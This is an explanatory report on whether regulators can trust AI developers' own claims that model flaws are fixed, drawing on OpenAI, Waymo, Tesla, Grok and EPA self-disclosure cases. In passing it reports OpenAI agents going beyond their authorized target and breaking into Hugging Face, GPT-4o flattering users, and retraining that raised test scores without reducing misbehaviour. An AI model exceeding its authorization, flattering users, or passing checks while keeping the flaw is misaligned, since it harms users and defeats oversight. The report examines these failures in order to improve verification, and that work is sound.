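# Can regulators trust AI developers' own attestations that a model flaw has been fixed?

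## What a developer claims when it says a flaw is fixed

Regulators rarely repair an AI product themselves. When a chatbot gives harmful advice or a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, the company that built the system changes it and then reports the change, and sometimes the case ends there. Some laws set a cure period, during which a firm told of a violation can correct it and avoid penalties, and the firm's own word may be the only evidence of the correction. How far to trust that word is a current question. Waymo has recalled driverless cars, European regulators have opened investigations into the chatbot Grok, and in June 2026 several US states subpoenaed OpenAI over the safety of people who use ChatGPT. OpenAI responded that it already had protective measures in place (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*).

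In this report, a flaw is repeatable behavior by an AI system that breaks a law, a rule or the developer's own stated limits. A fix is any change meant to remove a flaw or make it rarer, such as adding a filter or retraining the model. An attestation is a developer's formal statement to a regulator that it has fixed a flaw. Verification is a check of that statement by someone other than the developer, using evidence the developer does not control. A demonstration on the developer's own machines, with questions the developer picked, is therefore not verification, even if the developer is honest.

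### Four meanings of "fixed"

A developer that writes "we have fixed the problem" may mean any of these:

- It shipped a change.
- The reported examples no longer fail.
- The failure rate, which is the share of relevant inputs or situations in which the flaw appears, fell below a stated level.
- It removed the cause.

A developer can truthfully assert the weakest of these and leave the reader to assume the strongest. Quality managers in other industries guard against part of this confusion by defining separate terms. In ISO 9000, the international standard for quality-management vocabulary, a "correction" eliminates a detected nonconformity, according to *Cause Analysis and Corrective Action* from ANSI, the US standards body. ANSI's *Corrective Action vs. Preventive Action* quotes the definition of a "corrective action", which eliminates the cause and prevents recurrence. For example, scrapping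 a bad part is a correction, while changing the process that made it is a corrective action.

Google's handling of some medical searches in January 2026 shows how little it can take to make the reported examples stop failing. The Guardian had found that AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of Google's results, gave normal ranges for liver tests without explaining that the ranges vary with age, sex and other factors. Summaries then disappeared for "What is the normal range for liver blood tests?" and a close variant, but reporters who typed "LFT reference range" still got one, according to Business Standard's *Google removes some AI health summaries after wrong advice sparks alarm*. Storyboard18's *Google pulls AI Overviews from select medical searches after Guardian investigation* described checks some hours later in which none of the reworded searches produced a summary. Google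 still showed summaries for health searches in general, according to Android Authority's *Google AI Overviews pulled over wrong medical advice*. The British Liver Trust objected, in comments reported by DRWF's *AI generated health summaries removed after reports*, that Google could shut off the summary for a single search without addressing the larger problem.

Claims about a rate are more informative but come with more conditions. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI reported that an update had reduced responses that fell short of its desired behavior by 65 to 80% in conversations touching on psychosis, suicide or emotional reliance. On a set of more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations, automated grading rated the new model 92% compliant and its predecessor 27%. OpenAI warned that error rates on such tests do not represent ordinary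 traffic, and that real cases are rare enough for small differences in measurement to change the numbers substantially. It also gave no starting rate for live traffic. Readers therefore learn that bad responses became much rarer, but they cannot work out how many remain, which they would need to know to judge whether the flaw is below a stated level.

Even a failure rate of zero on a test doesn't settle whether the cause is gone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported results on an evaluation that the company built after its agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. A critical reply, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, argued that the wider evidence fits a "whack-a-mole" approach to safety training, which suppresses particular behaviors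 without fixing the underlying problem.

### Why a model is not a leaking valve

Checking a fix to a language model has very little in common with checking a repair in a factory, where an inspector who ordered a leaking valve replaced can come back, look at the new valve and see whether it drips.

A model's output is partly random, so the same question can get a safe answer one time and a dangerous one the next. Chen, Zaharia and Zou tracked how OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed between March and June 2023, and they also repeated questions to the same version. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites their work as showing that the answers differed on 2.8% and 7.0% of repeats. For that reason alone, rerunning a reported example once and getting a safe answer is weak evidence that the flaw is fixed.

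The range of inputs tested matters even more than chance, because nobody can try every wording and the failure rate depends heavily on which situations the tester counts as relevant. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), an editorial in the journal eClinicalMedicine, describes a trial in which chatbots working alone from medical scenarios reached 95% diagnostic accuracy, but members of the public who used chatbots on the same scenarios identified the condition in only 35% of cases. Conversation length also matters. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) concerns dangers that a model can recognize only by considering earlier messages or an earlier conversation. In the company's tests of long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases where the user might harm someone else. A developer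 that tested only single questions would have missed both the flaw and the difference in improvement.

There is usually no faulty part to inspect, either. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) notes that a language model has no source code that an auditor could read to understand its behavior. Its habits come from training, in which the developer rewards some outputs over others, and a habit can appear in situations other than those where it was rewarded. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a harmless case in unusual detail. The company's models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins far too often, and investigators found that a training reward for a "Nerdy" personality option favored answers with such creatures in them. That option accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblin mentions, but during training the habit also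 grew, at nearly the same relative pace, in answers without that personality.

Finding this took OpenAI months, even with full access to its own training records. Developers often have only a partial explanation. After an April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter its users and endorse their doubts and anger, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave an "early assessment" that several changes that each seemed beneficial alone had together caused the behavior. Test results before launch had generally looked good.

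A fix can also disappear when the developer later changes the product. In October 2025, Kirgis and colleagues ran 14 scripted conversations with ChatGPT-5 through its API, the connection that software developers use. They compared the results with an earlier benchmark's August run of the same 14 openings. In August the model showed roughly ten times as many harmful behaviors, such as reinforcing a delusion, as helpful ones. By October the proportions had reversed, under the same model name. The sample is small, and behavior improved in this case, but providers can alter a model's weights (the numbers that training sets), its safety policies or the systems that serve it without changing the access point, as *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) notes. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) looked at nine companies that sell access to their own models and found none that lets an outsider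 confirm that the model in service is the one in the published safety evaluation.

### The common kinds of fix

The quickest fix is to add an instruction to the standing text that the model receives before every conversation. OpenAI did this late on a Sunday night in the flattery episode, before it had a longer-term remedy. An instruction does not remove the tendency the model learned in training. The goblin case shows this unusually clearly. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause of the goblin habit, so the company used an instruction to suppress it in its coding tool Codex. OpenAI then published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the habit back.

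An output filter is separate software that checks what the model has written and blocks or replaces bad answers. The model still produces those answers, and the filter protects users only from the ones it recognizes, and only when they reach the model through a service that runs the filter. For example, Abraham and Bucknall point out that Microsoft's Azure service applies content filtering to OpenAI models by default, while OpenAI's own API does not have that filtering.

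A developer can also restrict a feature or limit who may use it. A complete restriction can protect users better than anything else on the list, because nobody can reach the feature. But it leaves the behavior in every other part of the product. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and goblin mentions dropped in GPT-5.4. The next model, GPT-5.5, never offered that personality but mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had.

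Returning to an earlier version undoes whatever the latest update introduced. OpenAI took about 24 hours to do this for GPT-4o. The developer may still want the improvements that came with the withdrawn update, so the same changes can return in a later release. The earlier version also brings back its own faults. When Kirgis and colleagues tested GPT-4o in ChatGPT about five months later, it still showed three times as many harmful behaviors per turn as GPT-5, weighted by severity, though OpenAI may have updated the model again by then.

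Retraining changes the model itself and is the only fix here that can remove a learned tendency. In the goblin case, OpenAI deleted the offending reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But the effects of retraining are hard to confine. Chen, Zaharia and Zou, in *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023), found that GPT-4 had become much worse at following many instructions between versions. In a milder example, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that after the October 2025 update, the score for handling forbidden sexually exploitative material rose from 0.785 to 0.910, while the score for extremism fell from 0.933 to 0.925. Retraining can also look successful without fixing the flaw. When Anthropic trained on cases close to a test, the test result improved but misbehavior on separate audits did not change.

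### A medical chatbot, worked through

Suppose a company's chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in 2 of every 100 relevant conversations. Counting those cases requires a definition of "dangerous." A workable one comes from *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos et al., 2025), in which physicians graded a chatbot's answer as unsafe if any part of it could harm a patient who acted on it. The hypothetical 2% is lower than the rates in that study, which ranged from 5% to 13% across four chatbots. Newer models have since replaced those chatbots, according to *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*.

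Suppose the chatbot has 50,000 relevant conversations a week and gives dangerous advice in about 1,000 of them. Three users complain, and the regulator forwards their transcripts to the company. The company could then claim that the flaw is fixed in any of the four senses.

| What the company asserts | What it did | Dangerous conversations a week afterward |
|---|---|---|
| It shipped a change | Added an instruction to recommend seeing a doctor | Unknown, possibly still 1,000 |
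| The reported examples no longer fail | Blocked the three questions in the complaints | Slightly under 1,000 |
| The failure rate fell below a stated level | Retrained the model and measured 2 failures per 1,000 new conversations, against a limit of 5 | About 100, if the test resembles real use |
| It removed the cause | Found a training reward that favored reassuring answers, deleted it and retrained | Unknown until someone measures |

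The claim about reported examples is even weaker than it looks in the table, because the company might be able to make it without changing anything. If each of the three questions produces a dangerous answer one time in five, and the company replays each once, the chance of getting three safe answers is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%.

Only the claim about the rate describes what happens to users, so only that claim could protect them, and how well it does so depends on its terms. If the company sets its own limit, it can choose one the model already meets, such as 3 failures in 100. If it tests in English but half the dangerous advice goes to people writing in Spanish, the measured rate leaves those people out. Graders may also disagree about which responses are failures. In OpenAI's 2025 work on sensitive conversations, clinicians agreed on whether a response was acceptable only 71 to 77% of the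 time. Those were hard cases, but disagreement on anything like that scale would hide the difference between 2 failures in 100 and 2 in 1,000 unless the graders settled beforehand what counts as dangerous.

Removing the cause of a flaw is worth more in the long run. If the reward for reassurance caused the dangerous answers, deleting it should also prevent ones that no user has yet reported and keep the flaw out of the next model. But the company may have identified the wrong cause, or only one of several. A claim to have removed the cause is the best attestation an official could receive if a measured rate of dangerous answers supports it, but without that measurement it is a hypothesis about the model.

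An official who receives such a statement should start with the record: how AI fixes have fared when outsiders re-examined them, how self-reported corrections have worked in environmental enforcement, and what inspectors find when they go back to violations that firms had corrected. The official should then establish what the law lets the developer certify, and after that what the developer could save by under-fixing, which means making a cheaper or narrower change than the flaw requires and reporting it as a fix. The official can then insist on a statement specific enough to be proved false, one that names the version, the change, the failure rate and the test conditions. The next steps are to choose which claims to check and how many tests to run, look for ways the model could pass with the flaw still present, and decide who will retest it and how they will know that the model they test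 is the one the public uses. The official can decide whether to close the case on the developer's word only after completing these steps.

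## AI fixes that outsiders re-examined: Waymo, Tesla and Grok

Waymo, Tesla and xAI have each announced a fix to an AI system, and people outside the company then checked it. In all three cases they found evidence that the flaw still occurred, though the evidence is stronger in some cases than in others, and one fix partly worked.

Two of the cases involve the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency. A manufacturer that decides its vehicles have a safety defect files a recall report with NHTSA describing the defect, the number of vehicles and the remedy. When the defect is in software, the remedy can be an update that the company installs remotely, and the company itself reports that it has done so. The recall report then serves as an attestation. If NHTSA later doubts the remedy, it can open a recall query, an investigation into whether an earlier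 recall fixed the defect. Investigators can demand company records and test repaired vehicles themselves. Opening a query means that NHTSA has concerns, not that it has found that the fix failed.

### Waymo and the school buses

In September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus and then steered around its front. According to NHTSA, the car passed near students getting off and drove away past the bus's extended stop arm, the hinged sign used to make other drivers wait. The agency opened an investigation on October 17.

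In a recall filing published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the behavior to a software release dated August 20. The cars already had a feature meant to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and the August release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car stopped for a school bus could drive on to clear the path, even with the stop arm still out, because the software treated it as being in the way. Waymo's engineers identified the problem in October, and on October 30 the company decided to release a correction ahead of its normal schedule.

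On November 5 Waymo wrote to the Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) in Texas, where its cars had also been passing school buses. According to the district, the letter assured it that software updates were in place to resolve the issue. The district could check this itself because in 2024 it had put cameras on all 519 of its buses to catch drivers who pass illegally, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Austin ISD's lawyers replied on November 20 with a letter titled *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025). They counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo's letter. In one of the five, a camera recorded a Waymo car driving past a stopped bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road.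 The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the streets during the hours when school buses run, but Waymo declined.

The five violations do not quite prove the lawyers' conclusion that the updates were "clearly not working as intended". Waymo installed the updates gradually between November 5 and November 17, so some of those cars may still have been running the old software. But the violations do show that Waymo's assurance came too early. If the district described the letter accurately, Waymo told it on November 5, the day installation began, that the updates were already in place.

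Waymo announced a recall of 3,067 vehicles on December 5 and filed it five days later. Waymo reported that all of them had received the remedy by November 17 and needed no further work. The recall therefore put the November update on the official record without changing the cars. Some critics missed this, including Phil Koopman, who has worked on autonomous vehicle safety for about 30 years. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, he counted the November update and the December recall as separate failed repairs, although both refer to the same software.

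Waymo also wrote in the filing that validation had been successful, but it gave no test results and no rate at which updated cars still passed buses. The company told reporters that the updates had meaningfully improved performance (Shepardson, 2025, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*). Its position was that the fixes were sufficient to boost safety and that it would not suspend service (Axios, 2025, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*). Statements like these can be true even if a company's cars still break the law every week.

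The bus camera records are consistent with a claim that Waymo's cars had improved, but not with a claim that the flaw was gone. In early December the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo brought two cars for four hours of tests. The district's transportation director told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed. By mid-January the total was 24, five more than about eight weeks earlier. The lawyers' letter had put the earlier average at 1.5 a week, so the weekly rate had fallen by more than half. The real improvement was probably smaller, because the schools closed for the holidays during those eight weeks. Nobody outside Waymo knows how many stopped buses its cars met in either period.

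The best-documented of the later incidents happened on the morning of January 12, 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal transport accident investigator, gave a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a question to a remote assistant, an employee or contractor who advises driverless cars: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

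The update may have worked that morning as Waymo described. The car stopped, and nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that it left because its software determined that it was blocking the bus. But the district's concern was that Waymo cars were illegally passing stopped school buses, which a person's mistake could cause as easily as a software error. Waymo's description of the remedy does not mention remote assistants.

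Koopman argued that Waymo's explanation did not fit many of the earlier recordings either. The filing describes cars that stopped, or were stopping, and then drove on too soon, but Koopman said that in many of the videos the car did not visibly stop or even slow down. If so, the update addressed only one of several causes. Waymo has a partial answer. It wrote in the filing that the same release included other improvements to the cars' behavior around school buses, but it did not describe them.

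Waymo has also defended its record by comparing its cars with human drivers. It told an Austin television station that its cars had 12 times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and that their performance around buses had improved materially since the update. Austin's cameras had caught human drivers in more than 7,000 violations, so Waymo's 24 were a tiny share. Koopman replied that Waymo had only about 200 cars there, which makes 12 violations per 100 cars, compared with roughly 1 per 100 for human-driven cars. That comparison exaggerates the gap, because a robotaxi spends much more of the day on the road than a private car. According to the school district's police, about 98% of the people who received a violation in the first semester did not receive a second, which is more relevant to whether correction works. Waymo's cars share their software, so the company could correct all of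 them at once, but violations continued.

### What the Waymo recall query adds

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 and closed its original investigation. The query covers 2,895 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that NHTSA will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the incidents that followed it. According to the opening document, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), "a majority" of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after November 17, 2025, the date Waymo said it had finished the fix. The agency marked the total number as confidential.

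A majority of the incidents came after the fix, but that could be true even if the fix made them much less frequent, because the period after it was much longer. Waymo's first known incident of this kind was on September 22, 2025, about eight weeks before the fix, and almost a year had passed since the fix when the query opened. If the cars had illegally passed one bus a week before the fix and one a month afterward, there would have been about 8 incidents before it and 12 after it, even though the rate had fallen by three-quarters. To work out how the rate actually changed, an outsider would need the confidential total, the dates and some measure of how often the cars met stopped buses. The majority does show that incidents continued after every car had the update, which the five violations of November 2025 could not show.

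Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no traffic tickets since March 2026. It also said that it would answer NHTSA's questions and supported further discussion of how recall procedures should apply to driving software that changes over time (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). If the claim about tickets is right, the cars may now be much better than they were in January. It would also mean that the November update, which Waymo reported as the recall remedy, was not what stopped the tickets.

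Citations are an incomplete measure, though, because a car gets one only if a camera or an officer records the violation and someone then issues the ticket. Koopman suspected that many more incidents went unseen in places without cameras on their buses. According to Waymo's own filing, its first known incident did not lead to a citation, and the company found it through its own monitoring. Schools also close for the summer, so a large part of the period since March doesn't count. Waymo's case would be much more convincing if it published how many stopped school buses its cars had met since March and how many they had passed.

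### Tesla's recall of Autopilot

Unlike Waymo's driverless system, Tesla's Autopilot needs a driver to supervise its automatic steering and its cruise control, which adjusts to traffic. The flaw was that drivers could too easily stop supervising Autopilot or use it where it was not meant to be used. NHTSA had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role, according to its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024). On December 12, 2023, Tesla filed a recall covering about two million vehicles and accepted that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse."

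A letter that the agency later sent to the company, NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), lists the five parts of Tesla's remedy:

- An option to switch Autopilot on with a single pull instead of two. With this option on, a driver who overrides the steering by accident also cancels the cruise control, so the car slows down noticeably and the driver knows to take over.
- Stricter checks on the driver's attention when the car approaches traffic controls away from highways.
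- Closer monitoring of the driver just after Autopilot switches on.
- A one-week suspension from Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly ignore its warnings.
- Larger warnings, placed higher on the screen, in two of Tesla's models.

NHTSA opened a recall query on April 25, 2024, a little over four months after the filing. Its preliminary analysis had found 20 crashes in cars that already had the remedy. In nine, the car hit something in its path, such as a vehicle or a person. Six involved loss of control on slippery surfaces. In the other five, the driver had accidentally overridden the automatic steering, which turned it off but left the cruise control running. NHTSA had investigated all three types of crash before the recall.

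Twenty crashes among two million cars do not by themselves show that the remedy failed. Some drivers would have crashed under any remedy, and the count does not show whether crashes had become less frequent per mile. NHTSA asked Tesla for the mileage figures needed to work that out. The crash count was also less independent of the company than Austin's bus recordings were, because Tesla itself reported most of the crashes, under a standing order that requires manufacturers to do so.

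NHTSA had better grounds for concern about the remedy's design. In the last five crashes, the steering assistance stopped but the cruise control did not. The single-pull option is meant to prevent this, so those drivers presumably did not have it switched on. Tesla had not made it the default in cars already on the road, so owners had to find it in a menu. Drivers who are confused about what Autopilot is doing are unlikely to look for a setting that would make it clearer. Owners could also switch the option off again, and NHTSA's testers did so while driving. Tesla had told the agency that this part of the remedy required owners to opt in and was easy to reverse.

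The agency's test center also compared cars with and without the remedy. With the camera obscured, testers could not identify any difference in how the sequence of warnings to the driver began. NHTSA described the testing as preliminary, and it covered one condition, so the remedy may have made a difference when the camera had a clear view. But drivers who do not want to be monitored can cover the camera, and a remedy for misuse has to work for drivers who are trying to misuse the system. An official can learn more from this test and the optional setting than from the 20 crashes, because they identify circumstances in which parts of the remedy changed nothing.

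Tesla also changed the remedy after releasing it, adjusting the sensitivity of the monitoring that follows Autopilot's activation and the period over which the system samples the driver's attention. Outside the recall, it released updates to reduce skids on wet roads and high-speed collisions in turn lanes. NHTSA had raised both problems with Tesla before the recall, and later asked why Tesla had left them out. Such updates may well make the cars safer, but they also make the attestation harder to check, because a car tested after an update may behave differently from the one Tesla described when it filed the recall.

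### Grok's image restrictions

NHTSA can order a company to hand over documents. The people who checked xAI's chatbot Grok had no such power, but they could use the product. Elon Musk's companies offered Grok on the social network X and on its own website. In January 2026, users were having it alter photographs of real women, and some children, to make them look undressed. Desmarais reports in *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* that on January 14, after worldwide criticism, X announced technical restrictions meant to stop Grok from altering pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. The changes included a block on sexualized images in Grok's public posts on X, and further restrictions in unnamed places where such content is illegal.

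Nine reporters tested the new restrictions for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images*, published on February 3. The Irish Examiner's version of the story, *Grok still produces sexualized images*, describes the method in more detail. The reporters gave Grok fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked it to show the people in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. They invented stories in which the subject was a colleague, a friend or a stranger who had not agreed, and sometimes added that the subject was shy or had survived abuse. Grok produced sexualized images for 45 of 55 prompts between January 14 and 16, and for 29 of 43 on January 27 and 28.

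The reporters had consented to the use of their own pictures, so they could test a harmful behavior without harming anyone. The first round began the day X announced its changes, when some of them may not have been finished, but by the second round in late January X had had two weeks to complete them. The reporters also gave the same or nearly the same prompts to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, all of which declined to produce any images. Those refusals make it hard to argue that the requests were too ambiguous for a chatbot to recognize, or that no developer could have built a working safeguard at the time.

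Even the failed prompts were not always evidence that a safeguard had worked. Grok called the request inappropriate in only seven cases. In others it returned an error message, did not respond or made a picture of a different, apparently invented person. Counting every missing image as a refusal would therefore mistake malfunctions for working safeguards.

A second outside group, the European nonprofit AI Forensics, reported that users could get around the restrictions by going to Grok's own website instead of X, or by using its image and video tool, Grok Imagine. It also examined 2,000 user conversations on January 19 and found that an overwhelming majority depicted nudity or sexual activity. This second finding is weaker evidence against X's claim, because X had promised to protect real people, and a sexual image of an invented adult would not break that promise.

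On January 20 a Euronews reporter asked Grok for a sexual image and got a refusal, along with a statement that xAI had put blocks in place. An official who had tried only that prompt would have been reassured, even though Grok complied with most of Reuters' requests in rounds of testing before and after that date. Grok's statement about the blocks added no evidence, since a model can describe a safeguard that does not work.

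xAI did not answer Reuters' detailed questions, including whether it had changed anything between the two rounds. It repeatedly sent the reply "Legacy Media Lies". Euronews received the same words as an automatic response. Waymo at least gave outsiders an explanation that they could compare with the videos. xAI's reply contained nothing that anyone could test.

Officials generally applauded X's announcement, but the European Commission said it would assess the changes carefully, and on January 26 it announced an investigation into X. In early February Ofcom, the British media regulator, said it was still investigating X as a matter of the highest priority. A lawyer told Reuters that a company like xAI could face significant fines under Britain's Online Safety Act if it had not properly policed its tools.

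Part of the fix did work, however. Reuters found that Grok's public account on X was no longer producing the same flood of sexualized images. This helped the people in the photographs, because a public post can reach far more viewers than an image made in a private session. An official who asked only whether X had stopped the public posts could reasonably have judged the fix largely successful, but one who asked whether Grok still made such images of people without their consent would have judged it a failure.

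### Narrow fixes and missing successes

All three companies made real changes, but each change was narrower than the flaw. Waymo corrected one reason its cars drove past school buses, Tesla offered a setting that drivers could decline, and X closed the most visible of several ways to get the images from Grok. This can happen without dishonesty, because an engineer who finds a bug naturally describes the problem as that bug, while the parent of a child at a bus stop cares whether the car waits. A regulator who accepts the developer's description of the flaw has already accepted much of the developer's case that it is fixed.

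Outsiders were able to discover how narrow the fixes were because they had their own evidence. Austin had cameras on its buses, which it had bought to catch human drivers. NHTSA had a test center, and the Reuters reporters had their own photographs and access to a product that anyone could use. Many AI flaws are harder for outsiders to see. When a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in a private conversation, for example, the developer may hold the only record.

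These cases cannot show how often AI fixes fail, since they became known because something seemed wrong. NHTSA opened its two queries after incidents in vehicles that already had the remedy, and Reuters retested a product at the center of a scandal. Successes, such as a car waiting properly behind a school bus, usually go unreported, and even the one Reuters confirmed got only half a sentence in a story about what Grok was still doing. Other good results are also easy to overlook, such as the drop in harmful behavior that Kirgis and colleagues measured when they repeated their ChatGPT conversations in October 2025, although they were not checking a particular fix that OpenAI had announced. Estimating the share of fixes that fail would require checking all of them, or a random sample, including those nobody has complained about.

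## What environmental self-disclosure and audit privilege laws have shown

Environmental regulators in the United States have accepted firms' own reports of corrected violations for about thirty years, and on a much larger scale than AI regulators have. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a self-disclosure program that lowers penalties for firms that find, report and correct their own violations. EPA (2021) counted nearly 28,000 facilities that disclosed violations between 1995 and 2020. Many states also passed laws that let firms keep their internal audits secret or escape penalties for what they reported.

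Firms disclosed enough violations for researchers to study whether they behaved better afterward, which nobody can yet do for AI developers. Some firms improved, but the studies and EPA's records rarely show whether a firm had corrected the violation it reported, which is what an official who receives an attestation most needs to know.

### The bargain in EPA's Audit Policy

EPA adopted the program, known as the Audit Policy, in December 1995 and revised it in 2000. A civil penalty under US environmental law generally has two parts. One recovers the economic benefit the firm gained by not complying. The other, which EPA calls "gravity-based," punishes the firm according to how serious the violation was. A firm that meets all nine of the policy's conditions pays no gravity-based penalty. If it meets all but the first, which concerns how it found the violation, EPA cuts that penalty by 75%.

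Suppose a factory saved $20,000 by putting off a repair, and the gravity-based penalty would be $100,000. If inspectors find the violation, the factory owes $120,000. If it reports itself and meets all nine conditions, it owes at most $20,000, and if it meets all but the first, it owes at most $45,000. EPA can also waive the economic benefit when it is insignificant. The agency generally does not recommend criminal prosecution of a firm that qualifies, and it does not routinely request audit reports.

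The conditions, as EPA currently summarizes them, are:

1. The firm found the violation through an environmental audit or a compliance management system.
2. It found the violation voluntarily, and not through monitoring that the law already required.
3. It told EPA in writing within 21 days of discovery, or sooner if the law requires.
4. It came forward before a regulator would probably have found the violation, either alone or with a third party's information.
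5. It corrected the violation and remedied any harm, in most cases within 60 days of discovery.
6. It takes steps to prevent a recurrence.
7. The same or a closely related violation has not occurred at that facility in the past three years, or as part of a pattern across the firm's facilities in the past five.
8. The violation did not cause serious actual harm, possibly create an imminent and substantial danger, or break the terms of an order or settlement.
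9. The firm cooperates with EPA.

EPA's original policy, *Incentives for Self-Policing* (1995), allowed only 10 days after discovery to disclose a violation. EPA considers a violation discovered as soon as anyone who works for the facility or acts for it has reasonable, objective grounds to suspect one. A firm therefore cannot gain time by keeping the news from its lawyers, and it only has to admit that it may have broken the law.

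Under the fifth condition, the firm must certify in writing that it has corrected the violation. EPA explained in its revised policy, *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000), that this requirement makes firms publicly accountable for their commitments, through binding agreements where necessary. EPA was relying mainly on the consequences of a false statement and did not promise to visit the facility before granting the relief.

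Some violations cannot be corrected. For example, a firm that shipped hazardous waste without the required tracking document no longer has the waste. EPA may still reduce the penalty if the firm prevents a recurrence and takes any other steps needed to remedy the violation, but the "correction" is then largely a promise about future conduct.

EPA began evaluating the policy in 1998 and concluded that it was working well. By October 1999, about 670 organizations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities, and 88% of the users who answered a survey said they would use the policy again. Firms evidently liked the policy, but they would welcome a waived penalty whether or not their corrections lasted. EPA based its evaluation on surveys of its staff and of users, meetings, public comments and data on use of the policy, and did not list any inspections of corrected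 violations among its methods.

### How the online system closes a case

By 2015 EPA was receiving hundreds of disclosures a year and had trouble resolving them promptly. That December it opened eDisclosure, an online portal that sorts disclosures into two categories.

Category 1 covers certain violations of the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act (EPCRA), which requires facilities to report the hazardous chemicals they hold. For example, a company that discovers it never filed an annual chemical inventory has 21 days from discovery to disclose the violation and 60 days from discovery to file the missing form. It must certify the correction within 60 days of its disclosure, so the certificate can arrive as late as day 81. The portal then automatically issues a notice that the violation is resolved without a civil penalty. According to EPA's *Notice of eDisclosure Portal Launch*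 (2015), that notice is "conditioned on the accuracy and completeness of the submitter's disclosure." EPA promised to spot-check these cases, but ordinarily no official has to read the disclosure before the portal closes the case.

This is about as far as a regulator can go in accepting a firm's word, and EPA was careful about where it did so. EPA chose these violations partly because it had long experience with them and industry had suggested them. It also said that compliance with EPCRA's reporting requirements is easy to confirm, which matters more for AI. EPA excluded failures to report an actual chemical release from Category 1. It also excluded EPCRA violations that had brought the firm a significant economic benefit, since a firm that saves a lot by breaking a rule has more reason to misreport.

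All other disclosures go into Category 2, including every violation of the laws on air, water, waste and pesticides. For these, the portal sends only a letter acknowledging receipt. EPA decides whether the firm qualifies for a lower penalty only if it considers enforcement, and it told firms that it would verify the conditions then. If it never considers enforcement, it may never verify anything. The firm can also take 30 extra days to correct the violation without giving a reason. EPA did commit to screening Category 2 disclosures for "significant concerns" such as crimes and imminent hazards.

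EPA still described the same two categories on its website at the end of 2024.

### The Inspector General's report of 2022

In June 2022 EPA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, concluded that without more internal controls, the agency could not ensure that it was screening disclosures effectively. Half of EPA's ten regional offices were not screening Category 2 disclosures, according to *Where Have All My Disclosed Violations Gone?* (2022), a summary of the report by the law firm Thompson Hine. Region 5, which covers much of the Midwest, had no staff assigned to the task and no access to the eDisclosure system. Some regions had mistakenly believed that headquarters was responsible, according to JD Supra's *Agency Watchdog*, and the portal was not designed to flag serious cases.

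The number of disclosures cannot explain this. EPA had received an average of just over 540 a year since 2016, or about one a week per region if spread evenly, and a large share of those would have been Category 1 cases that did not need the same screening. More likely, no one had been clearly assigned the job. Kirkland's *EPA to Increase Review of Voluntary Self-Disclosures of Violations* reported that there was no written national guidance or training on how to screen, and most regions were screening inconsistently or not at all.

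At least one serious case entered the eDisclosure system. Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA Increases Scrutiny of Self-Reporting Through the eDisclosure System* describes a disclosure, included in the Inspector General's report, of a hazardous release that had forced the surrounding community to evacuate. Such a release would probably make the firm ineligible for a lower penalty.

The report also makes EPA's earlier statistics harder to interpret. In 2021, the agency said it had refused relief because of serious harm or imminent danger fewer than a dozen times, out of nearly 28,000 disclosing facilities. Firms with serious violations may rarely have tried to use the program, or EPA may not have noticed when they did. Both are probably true to some degree. The Inspector General looked at disclosures from about a year, ending in May 2022, so the findings do not show that screening was equally poor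 in the 1990s, when EPA staff dealt with firms individually.

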